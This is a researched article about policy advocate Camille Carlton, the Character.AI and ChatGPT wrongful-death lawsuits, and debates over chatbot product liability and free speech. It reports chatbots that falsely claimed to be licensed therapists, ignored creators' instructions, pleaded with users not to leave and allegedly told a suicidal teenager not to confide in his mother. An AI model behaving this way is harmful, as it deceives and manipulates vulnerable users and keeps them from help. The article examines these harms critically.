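# Camille Carlton on Companion-Chatbot Harms and Product Liability for AI Companies

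## Camille Carlton's work and role in the Character.AI lawsuit

Camille Carlton works on technology policy at the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a US nonprofit. She argues that companies should be legally liable for the injuries their chatbots cause, as carmakers are for injuries caused by unsafe cars. She thinks competition for users pushes companies to design chatbots that people come to depend on, and that some of those people get hurt.

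Much of Carlton's public work on the subject grew out of one lawsuit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The case concerned a companion chatbot, one built or marketed mainly for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the company behind the Character.AI app in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. CHT advised her lawyers. The parties settled in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether the app had caused his death.

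### From platform power to chatbots

Before joining CHT, Carlton studied platform power, governance and "shared prosperity" at UC Berkeley, according to Seton Hall Law's *Camille Carlton*, a short speaker biography. SXSW's *Camille Carlton*, a similar page for a festival in Texas, adds that she worked in the financial and health technology industries. Her master's degree, from the London School of Economics, is in development with a focus on technology and society. Her listed training is therefore in policy. Her argument also depends on claims about law and clinical psychology, which have to rest on evidence rather than on her training.

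The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) is a nonprofit co-founded by Tristan Harris, the technology ethicist who appeared in the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. Its aim is to align technology with "humanity's best interest", according to the Milken Institute's *Tristan Harris*. CHT publishes policy proposals, produces the podcast *Your Undivided Attention* and, by its own count, sends a newsletter to more than 180,000 subscribers.

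Carlton was commenting publicly on technology policy by 2022, at first mostly on social media. The Center for Humane Technology's *Press & Media* lists appearances on NBC and Bloomberg in January 2024, when senators questioned the heads of social media companies about child safety, and in Vermont's public media a few weeks later, on a state effort to protect children online. She began commenting on AI in 2023. That May, Tech Policy Press, a site for technology policy specialists, ran an article with Carlton titled "To Move Forward with AI, Look to the Fight for Social Media Reform", and in October Business Insider named her one of the top 100 people in AI.

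Carlton was policy director at the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) throughout the Character.AI case, and CHT still introduced her that way on its podcast in 2026. Her current title is Senior Director of Strategy and Impact, according to her CHT staff biography, *Camille Carlton*.

### The death and the lawsuit

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded Character.AI in November 2021. The app lets people chat with "Characters", most of which other users created. Investors valued the company at more than a billion dollars by March 2023, when it had no revenue. By 2025 it had over 20 million monthly users, most of them young, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*, the center's own account of the Garcia case.

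Setzer used the app from April 2023 until his death in February 2024. Meetali Jain, director of the Tech Justice Law Project and one of Garcia's lead lawyers, gave the fullest spoken account of the plaintiff's story when she appeared with Carlton on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?* (2024). Jain said the earliest conversations the lawyers could read were harmless factual questions and banter. Setzer then began a long role-play with a chatbot version of a *Game of Thrones* character, and it became romantic and sexual. When he wrote about suicide, some of the chatbot's replies discouraged it, while others returned to the subject and asked him to say more. Jain said the lawyers had found no message that pointed him to help or alerted his parents.

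All of this is one side's account. Jain also acknowledged on the podcast that "there may have been other factors at play in his real life". That matters legally because a plaintiff has to prove that the product caused the injury. No court ever weighed the evidence on that point.

Garcia, an attorney, emailed Jain about two months after her son died. In October 2024, she sued Character.AI, Google, Shazeer and De Freitas in federal court in Florida. CHT's case study dates the suit to November, which must be a mistake, because The New York Times reported on it on October 23.

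Jain said the core of the complaint was that Character.AI had put its app on the market without adequate safeguards. Her team based the wrongful death suit on product liability and consumer protection law. They also alleged unjust enrichment, arguing that the companies had profited from using a child's private thoughts as training data. In addition, they invoked laws against sexual abuse, although Jain acknowledged that those laws were not really written for cases where the abuser is a chatbot.

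The case also involved Google, which did not run the app. Jain argued that Google had at a minimum aided and abetted the harm by supplying computing worth at least tens of millions of dollars while knowing the risks. In August 2024, Google also made a $2.7 billion deal to license Character.AI's technology, and the two founders returned to work at Google.

Garcia and her lawyers wanted more than damages. Jain spoke of safeguards before launch, a moratorium on such chatbots for children under 18, and disgorgement, a remedy that takes away what a company gained wrongfully. Jain was openly unsure what disgorgement would involve in this case. It might require deleting the training data, retraining the model or destroying it.

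### The law behind the claims

Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers legally responsible for injuries caused by defective products. If a space heater tips over and sets a curtain on fire, its owner might claim a design defect, meaning a flaw in how the manufacturer designed it. The owner would usually try to prove this by showing that a safer design was feasible, such as one with a switch that cuts the power when the heater falls. In many states, the owner can win a design defect claim without proving that anyone was careless. The owner might also claim failure to warn if the manufacturer didn't tell buyers to keep the heater away from fabric.

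The owner could also claim that the manufacturer breached its duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to others. This claim depends on the manufacturer's conduct. A company that kept selling the same heater after receiving reports of fires would probably have breached the duty. Whichever claim the owner brings, the heater must have caused the fire. If a candle caused it, the claim fails, however bad the heater's design was.

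In *Garcia*, the safer design would be an app with working guardrails, such as showing a crisis line when a user writes about suicide. The app's age rating is relevant to warnings. Jain said both major app stores had listed Character.AI as suitable for everyone or for ages 12 and up until shortly before the suit, when the rating changed to 17 and up. On foreseeability, Carlton said both founders had co-authored a research paper at Google about people's tendency to treat AI as human and the harms that follow. If she is right, it would be hard for them to argue that the danger was unforeseeable, although knowing about a general risk is not the same as foreseeing a particular death.

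These rules vary by state. Carlton said on the same podcast that the case might have come out differently in another state, and she saw this as a reason to clarify liability nationwide.

### The ruling, the settlement and the bankruptcy

The defendants filed a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end a case early. In deciding such a motion, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. On May 21, 2025, the judge let most of the claims go forward, including those that depended on treating the app as a product. CHT calls the decision "a significant precedent". It was significant as the first ruling of its kind, but a federal trial court's decision does not bind other courts. The judge had also not yet heard any evidence, so the ruling did not establish what had happened to Setzer.

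The case moved on to discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath, but a settlement in January 2026 ended it early. The parties did not disclose the terms, so there is no public figure for what the claims were worth. Because the case settled, there was also no verdict on design, warning or causation. The settlement may have been a good outcome for Garcia, but it left those who hoped the case would establish a rule with the May 2025 ruling as the suit's main legal result.

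On October 12, 2026, Character.AI announced that it had entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy and was looking for a buyer, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". One could read the bankruptcy as the effect Carlton wants liability to have, but the company had also lost its founders and dozens of other staff to Google and had struggled to bring in revenue. It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed.

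### What CHT did, and what Carlton did

CHT was an "expert consultant" to Garcia's lawyers, and its case study describes technical, communications and policy work. CHT researched Character.AI's design and the psychological risks of similar chatbots, and briefed the legal team on how the technology worked. It also helped frame the case publicly as a result of the race to build ever more powerful AI, and counted more than 150 pieces of media coverage by June 2025. For the policy work, it took the case to officials, including those at the European Commission and at a conference for state attorneys general. CHT also credits cases like Garcia's with prompting the chatbot bills that seven states introduced in 2025. This is plausible, but the only evidence it gives is that the bills came after the cases.

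On the November 2024 podcast, Jain described setting up test characters with explicit instructions to avoid kissing and sexual activity, and said the chatbots were ignoring them within minutes. Chatbots posing as therapists insisted that they were real, licensed professionals, and the testers sometimes wondered whether a person had taken over. Carlton said of "all of our testing" that the chatbots kept producing replies that departed from their creators' instructions. She argued from this that the company, which trained the underlying model, controls a character's behavior far more than the user who names it and writes a few lines of description. Neither of them said how many trials there were or how often the instructions held, so the tests are good evidence that chatbots could ignore their instructions but weak evidence of how often they did.

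Carlton's own share of this is harder to establish. The Center for Humane Technology credits the research and briefings to the organization and does not name the staff who did them. Carlton says "we" when she discusses the tests, and in the center's 2026 podcast episode *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future* she refers to "when we worked on the character.ai case". As head of policy, she very likely contributed to most of the work. Only her public explanations of the case, on the podcast, to reporters and at conferences, can be traced to her by name. The legal theory came from Jain and the other lawyers.

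Advising lawyers is also different from testifying. An expert witness gives an opinion under oath and faces cross-examination, and a consultant normally does neither. Carlton did not appear at a Senate subcommittee's hearing on chatbot harms on September 16, 2025. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, names the five witnesses, who were Garcia, two other parents, an advocate from Common Sense Media and a psychologist from the American Psychological Association.

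### Carlton's public record since the lawsuit

The podcast with Jain came out on November 7, 2024, about two weeks after news of the suit, and was meant for the general audience of the Center for Humane Technology (CHT). Reporters soon began asking Carlton about chatbots. In one week that December, as another suit accused Character.AI of harming a teenager and Texas opened an investigation, she appeared in coverage by Ars Technica, the New York Post and The Washington Post, according to CHT's *In the Press*.

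In early 2025, Carlton's talks were more likely to reach officials. In February she discussed companion chatbots in a 40-minute session for FPS BOSA, a Belgian federal ministry, and on March 10 she spoke at SXSW in a session that the European Union presented. The Florida court took up the motion to dismiss at the end of April, and within three days she appeared in Politico Pro, MLex and Ars Technica, according to a later version of CHT's press list. The first two are subscription services that lobbyists and lawyers read for work. On May 1 she appeared in an Axios piece on Meta's plans for chatbots as friends.

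On August 26, 2025, Carlton returned to the Center for Humane Technology's podcast for the episode *How OpenAI's ChatGPT Guided a Teen to His Death*. It covered *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit by the parents of a 16-year-old who had used ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. She also spoke that year at EmTech MIT, a conference for people who work in technology, where MIT Technology Review's *Camille Carlton* described her as a resource for "trailblazing litigation against major tech companies". She argued for liability in an interview for the podcast *RegulatingAI*, which Mukherjee summarized for The American Bazaar.

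In 2026 she and her colleague Pete Furlong presented "The AI Roadmap", a set of seven principles for building and governing AI, on CHT's podcast. In a newer version of her biography, CHT also credits her with a TED Talk that year.

In much of this record, Carlton is commenting on cases in which CHT was helping the plaintiffs. CHT's podcast hosts have said that it worked on *Raine* as well as *Garcia*. The consulting work gave her a closer view of the product than most commentators had. It also means that her descriptions of the facts usually follow the plaintiffs' version, though that doesn't make them wrong. In November 2024 she called the claim that Character.AI should bear responsibility "our assertion". CHT's case study openly states its consulting role, and the notes to the *Raine* episode state that the podcast reflects CHT's views and that nothing in it is "on behalf of the Raine family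 or the legal team".

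## How chatbot design harms users, in Carlton's account

Carlton describes the harm from chatbots as a chain of causes. Companies compete for users and their data, so they train models to hold personal, emotional conversations and build apps that feel like talking to a person. Over months, some users grow attached and withdraw from family and friends. If one of them then has a crisis, the app keeps the conversation going when it should stop or bring in help. Carlton developed this account in her work on *Garcia*, and in 2025 she and CHT extended it to ChatGPT.

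There is good evidence for some of these steps. Others depend almost entirely on what plaintiffs allege.

### Competition and human-like design

Harris made most of the commercial argument, on the Center for Humane Technology's November 2024 podcast with Carlton and Jain. He said that a startup that investors value at a billion dollars has to grow fast, so it will flatter users, sexualize conversations and do whatever else keeps people in the app. He called this a "race to intimacy". Carlton added that Character.AI's terms of service let the company retrain its model on everything users typed, which would give it a second reason to want long, personal conversations.

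Carlton focused on anthropomorphic design, meaning choices that make a chatbot seem human, such as having it claim feelings, a body or a daily life. She said Character.AI had used it intentionally to keep Setzer online longer. In one of her examples, a chatbot apologized for a slow reply, saying it had been having dinner. Others claimed they could reach out and touch the user, or inserted "um" into their replies. The company later added voice calls with characters, in which users could often hear the voice of the celebrity being imitated.

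Carlton called the dinner excuse "fully unnecessary", which seems right, but the excuse doesn't show intent. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so a model could mention having dinner without being designed to. Character.AI may have trained its model to make such claims, or it may have noticed them and left them in because users liked them. Internal documents could have answered this, but *Garcia* settled before any became public at a trial.

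The incentive is also less simple than it was for social media. A social network that sells advertising earns more when people scroll for longer. Character.AI sold subscriptions, and a chatbot company pays for the computing power behind every reply, so an extra hour of chat from a subscriber can lose it money. The company still wants to keep its subscribers and collect conversations for training. Carlton's argument still holds, but it implies that companies will try to keep subscribers loyal more than they will try to lengthen their chats.

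Character.AI could answer that its users wrote many of the characters. Carlton's reply is that the company's own model is in control. She relies mainly on the plaintiffs' tests, in which characters soon turned sexual even though they had been instructed not to. Jain said the team ran "multiple rounds" of these tests but didn't say what the testers typed. Their prompts matter because a tester looking for a failure can steer a conversation toward one.

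Jain also said the team didn't know what training data had led to the behavior, but Carlton said the model had probably learned from child sexual abuse material, citing Stanford researchers who had found such images in public datasets. That inference is weak because images in a dataset are little evidence of what text a chatbot was trained on.

### Attachment and withdrawal

Carlton said on the podcast that she was most shocked by the "smaller, more nuanced" ways the chatbots built a relationship with users. They produced lines such as "Please don't ever leave me" and others expressing hope that the user would never fall in love with anyone in the real world. She thinks these lines affect users gradually, over "months and months", and that teenagers are more susceptible because their brains are still developing. She also cited app store reviews by people who believed they were talking to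 a human.

Researchers have since studied how chatbots plead with users not to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School (not Daniel De Freitas, the Character.AI founder) and his colleagues examined 1,200 real goodbyes on popular companion apps. In 37% of them, the chatbot responded with a tactic such as a guilt appeal or a hint that the user would miss something. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, these manipulative replies increased engagement after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. One wellness app in the sample used no such tactics, so companies can evidently build a companion without them.

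This is the strongest evidence for any single step in Carlton's account, but the experiment measured only the minutes after a goodbye, so it can't show that the same messages keep someone using the app for a year. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and some said the tactics made them want to quit the app.

The second mechanism is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, even when that is harmful. In *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, a podcast discussion hosted by Laine Perfas (2026), Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, explained how sycophancy might draw people away from each other. A friend sometimes tells you to get out of bed, or that you owe someone an apology. This is unpleasant to hear, but Perry thinks people grow through that friction, and a chatbot that always takes their side removes it.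 Her explanation is plausible, but it rests on her reasoning as an expert rather than on a measured effect.

Withdrawal may also be harder for parents to notice than it was with social media. Jain pointed out that a child's conversations with a chatbot are private, with no public posts for friends or family to see. Garcia had warned her son about sextortion and online predators, but she hadn't known to warn him about this kind of app.

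### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September. On August 26, 2025, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive business practices (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*).

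In its notes to Carlton's podcast episode on the case, the Center for Humane Technology draws a parallel with Setzer's. It writes that Character.AI "specializes in artificial intimacy" and ChatGPT doesn't, but the companies behind both want to keep the user engaged. In an accompanying article without a byline, *Key Takeaways* (2025), the Center blames four features of GPT-4o, the model Adam used: constant follow-up questions, friend-like language, flattery, and a memory that stored intimate details.

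The article also reports that Adam's use rose to four hours a day by March 2025, that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times to his 213, and that the number of messages flagged for self-harm grew tenfold in four months. All three figures come from the parents' *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, and CHT presents them as facts. The complaint's more exact figure for daily use is 3.7 hours. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week to more than 20, so "tenfold" is fair but generous.

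The comparison of ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions of suicide with Adam's 213 is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because ChatGPT writes far more than its users do. In one exchange quoted by PolitiFact, Adam called ChatGPT "my only friend" in a message of about 30 words, and the reply ran to 384. A reply urging someone to call a suicide hotline also counts as a mention of suicide. The total therefore mixes encouragement with attempts to help, and telling them apart requires reading the transcripts.

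The quoted transcripts are much more damaging. According to the complaint, after Adam described a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT replied that it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about his pain. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to and suggested making their chat "the first place where someone actually sees you". If the quotations are accurate and fairly chosen, they are direct evidence that a chatbot discouraged a suicidal teenager from seeking help at home.

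OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. It said a full reading of the chat history shows that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported recurring suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he used it. He had also told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

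The complaint supports part of this. In it, the parents quote Adam writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, and they concede that ChatGPT often suggested he reach out for help. The two sides disagree more about what ChatGPT did next. The parents say it went on discussing suicide in detail after each suggestion. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts don't clear OpenAI, because the parents allege that the design was "a substantial factor" in his death, not its only cause.

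OpenAI's statements support Carlton's claim about failed intervention. When the suit became public, a spokesperson said that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes become less reliable in long interactions", according to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT killed my son* (2025). The complaint also cites test results from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, a later model. GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one harmful question at a time, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The second test may also have been harder in other ways, but a drop that large is a serious problem in a product that people use for hours at a time.

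It is less clear what OpenAI knew about Adam while he was alive. His parents allege that its systems tracked his decline in real time and flagged 377 messages, 23 of them with over 90% confidence. They sued before discovery, so these numbers may come from running his chat logs through OpenAI's moderation tool afterward. According to the complaint, the last photograph he uploaded, which showed his preparations, scored 0% for self-harm risk. This terrible failure of detection is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI saw the danger and chose to ignore it.

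The parents allege that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch up to May 13, 2024, a day before a Google event, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. If so, competition made the product less safe. CHT makes the stronger claim that OpenAI designed the model to make people dependent, and these allegations aren't evidence of that.

The complaint's best evidence on sycophancy has a similar limit. OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" concerned an update released in late April 2025, about two weeks after Adam died. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. That explanation fits Carlton's view that companies train models to please people in the moment, but it also suggests that a model can become sycophantic without anyone intending to make users dependent.

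The case has moved slowly. In February 2026, a judge grouped it with 11 others as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases" and paused them all until a new judge could take over, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. By December 1, the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, and the parties still disputed whether ChatGPT is a product, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

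### The wider wave of lawsuits

Many of these suits involve adults, although the two best-known cases involve teenagers. Only two of the first eight ChatGPT cases that lawyers asked the court to group involved minors, and five concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). A later plaintiff, a California man with bipolar disorder, alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Carlton's point about developing brains can't explain injuries to adults, so her account of those injuries has to rely on the design itself or on other vulnerabilities.

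In July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers told the San Francisco court that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Microsoft is a defendant alongside OpenAI. By late 2025, the two organizations behind *Garcia* had also taken on five other families with claims against Character.AI, its founders and Google.

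One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, a year after Adam Raine. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, 2026) that the chats convinced Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticized death. If the family is right, the problem continued after OpenAI promised in August 2025 to keep improving its safeguards.

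Some suits concern harm to people other than the user. One state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to Stein-Erik Soelberg's killing of his mother. His estate is suing separately, blaming ChatGPT for his suicide. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to put the estate's suit on hold for the state case, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Families of people killed in a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are also suing. They allege that OpenAI had banned the shooter's account for violent content months earlier and never told the police, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page by their law firm, Edelson.

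Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Their main charge is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they weren't. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent. They cite sycophancy and mimicry of human emotion as signs that the company was building dependency, which is close to Carlton's argument. But a state can win on the main charge by proving that OpenAI's safety claims were misleading, without showing that dependency injured anyone.

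Not every suit therefore supports Carlton's account. In October 2026, for example, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over a schedule that ChatGPT allegedly gave her for reducing her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Bad medical advice can kill someone who feels no attachment to a chatbot. The number of suits also depends on publicity and on how actively law firms look for clients.

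### Does the design cause the harm?

The best-known controlled study is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025), a randomized trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The researchers had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

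The results only partly fit Carlton's account. People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers didn't assign how long anyone used it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than resulted from it. The features they did assign had mixed effects. Voice, which makes a chatbot seem more human, was at first associated with less loneliness and dependence than text, though the advantage shrank among heavy users. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones made people slightly lonelier but tended to make them less dependent.

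The trial is also weak evidence about what happened to Adam Raine. Participants used ChatGPT for an average of about five minutes a day, compared with his 3.7 hours, and none were children. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without it. It does count against a simple version of Carlton's claim, that each human-like feature makes the typical user worse off. But it provides little evidence about whether such features endanger a small number of heavy, vulnerable users, like those in the lawsuits.

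Experiments have also found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that a short session with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. People who used one daily for a week felt less lonely after their sessions. The paper attributed much of the effect to users feeling heard, which is also what Carlton worries about. A one-week study can't detect whether a chatbot that relieves loneliness in the short term leaves someone with fewer friends a year later.

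More than a quarter of US adults, and nearly 40% of those under 50, use chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes, according to a survey that Laine Perfas cites. Even a rare harm could therefore affect many people. With so many users, it is also likely that some will die by suicide for reasons unrelated to a chatbot. OpenAI claimed over 700 million weekly users in August 2025. At the worldwide suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year, around 60,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect.

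Thirty-three lawsuits can't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers that number. People a chatbot talked out of suicide have no reason to sue, so they wouldn't appear in court records even if there were thousands of them.

A dated chat log from an individual case shows what the chatbot produced, what the user had already disclosed and whether any safeguard worked. Several similar logs make it harder for a company to call the next failure unforeseeable. But logs can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. In court, evidence of that has to come from the person's history, other witnesses and experts. The jury decides whether the design was a substantial factor in one death, so OpenAI could win or lose *Raine* whether or not ChatGPT prevents more suicides than it contributes to.

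## Whether a chatbot is a product and its output protected speech

Families who sue a chatbot company have to get past its legal defenses before a jury hears any evidence of harm. Internet companies have long relied on Section 230 and the First Amendment. They can also defeat a product liability claim by showing that they offer a service or a set of ideas, not a product. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled provisionally on the product and free speech arguments in *Garcia*, mostly in Garcia's favor.

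### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, shields online services from most liability for content that others supply. If a customer posts a defamatory review of a restaurant, the restaurant's owner can usually sue the customer but not the website. The law doesn't shield a service from liability for content that it helps to create.

Carlton argues that Section 230 matters less for chatbots. Users write the posts on a social network, but Character.AI's own model writes its characters' replies. A company could answer that the user's prompts shaped the reply, but that seems weak, because someone who types "I'm lonely" hasn't written the chatbot's response. Conway's order in *Garcia* did not address Section 230, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*, and the National Law Review expects AI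 companies to raise it in other cases.

The First Amendment stops the government from punishing most speech, including through court-ordered damages. Character.AI relied on this defense, and its lawyer wrote that "the medium makes no difference." The company cited earlier suits that blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on the game Dungeons & Dragons, according to Courthouse News.

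Carlton's answer to Section 230 may strengthen this second defense. If the chatbot's words belong to the company and not to its users, the company can claim a speaker's rights in them. In *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), lawyers at Crowell & Moring describe the same trade-off for social media features, though they think a federal judge's order of August 2026 casts doubt on whether courts will accept it. Character.AI didn't press this claim. In Conway's account, it relied on its users' right to receive the chatbot's output. Eric Goldman, a law professor who criticized the ruling on his blog in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks this choice gave up some of the company's best arguments. It also let the company avoid saying who had written the words, which could matter if someone sued it for defamation.

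### What Conway decided

Megan Garcia attached the 49-page order to her Senate statement, *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025). In the order, Conway first agreed with Character.AI that it could assert its users' First Amendment rights. She compared the company to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a drinking-age law on behalf of young male customers.

Character.AI still had to show that its chatbot's output was speech, and Conway found that it hadn't explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The company had compared its characters to those in video games. Conway replied that a resemblance wasn't enough. The Supreme Court protected games because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music, so Character.AI had to explain how its output did something similar.

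Conway took guidance from a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about social media. Barrett wrote that a platform carries out its own expressive choice when it programs an algorithm to remove posts taking a particular position. She thought it less clear that anyone makes such a choice when an algorithm shows users whatever it predicts they will like, or when a language model is used to determine what counts as hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like these less clear cases "at this stage of the litigation". She was therefore "not prepared to hold" that it was speech, but she did not rule that it wasn't.

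Conway acknowledged that courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products. They have rejected claims that a violent video game was a defective product, for example. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product when a plaintiff alleged that its design distracted a driver, who then hit him. Conway similarly treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

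Garcia's complaint concerned both the chatbot's content and the app's design. She objected to sexual messages and remarks about suicide. She also alleged that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects" and let the product claims proceed.

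She also let Garcia proceed against Google as the maker of a component, because of allegations that Google had contributed technology and helped integrate it into the app. Goldman worries that this reasoning could make any company that supplies a language model liable for whatever its customers build. That may overstate the risk, because Conway relied on allegations that Google did much more than supply a model, including providing computing services tailored to Character.AI's needs.

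### Why the ruling settled so little

To survive a motion to dismiss, Garcia only had to allege facts that would make her claims plausible if true. This standard can be easy to meet. For example, Conway let Garcia proceed with her claim that Character.AI broke a Florida law against simulating sex online with a minor, because neither side had offered more than a bare assertion about whether text messages can count as simulated sex. After discovery, the defendants could have asked for summary judgment, a ruling based on the evidence. Goldman points out that Google might then have shown that it had fixed the problems its researchers had warned about.

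Companies cannot automatically appeal a federal judge's refusal to dismiss a case, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE). They usually need the judge's permission to appeal early. Judge Conway refused permission in July 2025, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). An appeals court decision would have bound federal judges in Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The settlement ruled out such a decision, and the order remains one trial judge's provisional view.

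### How the plaintiffs' side described it

Carlton's own statement on the ruling was enthusiastic but made no specific legal claim. She called it "a tidal shift" and "the most significant challenge yet" to a Silicon Valley culture of profiting from defective AI products. The unsigned text around her statement, in the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, stated that the court had recognized that AI systems can be products, which is accurate if one adds Conway's exception for ideas and expressions. It also described the defendants' motions as "almost all categorically denied", which is roughly right, though Conway did dismiss one claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at Setzer and not at his mother.

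The Center for Humane Technology wrongly wrote in its case study that the ruling "pierced the corporate veil by keeping the Character.AI co-founders as defendants". Piercing the veil means disregarding the legal separation between a company and its owners, so that the owners are liable for what the company did. In Florida, a plaintiff must prove that the owners dominated the company, used it for fraud or another improper purpose, and caused injury by doing so.

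Conway made no such finding. The founders had argued that a Florida court lacked jurisdiction over them. Garcia conceded that the usual grounds for jurisdiction didn't apply and relied on the veil-piercing theory. Conway wrote only that Garcia's allegations "conceivably could support" it. She gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence and allowed the founders to file their motion again after that. They refiled it, and Garcia's lawyers were still opposing it in September 2025.

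Garcia's lawyers also overstated the free speech ruling. The Tech Justice Law Project's memo on the decision includes the takeaway that the chatbot's outputs "are not protected speech". The lawyers had argued this, but Conway declined to decide it.

Carlton is more cautious about precedent in general. She warns of a "snowball of precedent", which the Center for Humane Technology's *What Would We Lose If Machines Had Legal "Speech"?* describes as old rulings being applied to technologies the original judges couldn't have imagined, with each ruling adding weight to the next. The article's example is Section 230, which is a statute rather than a precedent, though judges did extend it well beyond the online forums of 1996. Carlton's concern is reasonable, and her opponents share it. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), FIRE warned that early rulings on new media can become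 "defaults" for decades, and it feared that *Garcia* would be one of them.

The same article reports arguments that two guests, not Carlton, made on CHT's podcast in July 2025. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, thinks the First Amendment exists to protect human expression and shouldn't cover text that a machine generates without human intention. Jain objected to the argument about users' rights, calling it "a back door" that leads to "complete immunity". CHT adds that Judge Conway rejected the companies' argument "for now". But she accepted that the company can invoke its users' rights, which is the part Jain objected to most.

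### The critics' case

FIRE called Conway's free speech analysis "cursory" and argued that she had overlooked how expressive language models are and how many people have rights at stake. In announcing its brief, FIRE also said that the ruling breaks with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. Clay Calvert, a First Amendment scholar, argued in AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) that the ruling "misses the mark". Goldman wrote that stringing words together is speech, and that a court can ask who the speaker is but not whether there is any speech. He also noted that Barrett's opinion isn't binding law.

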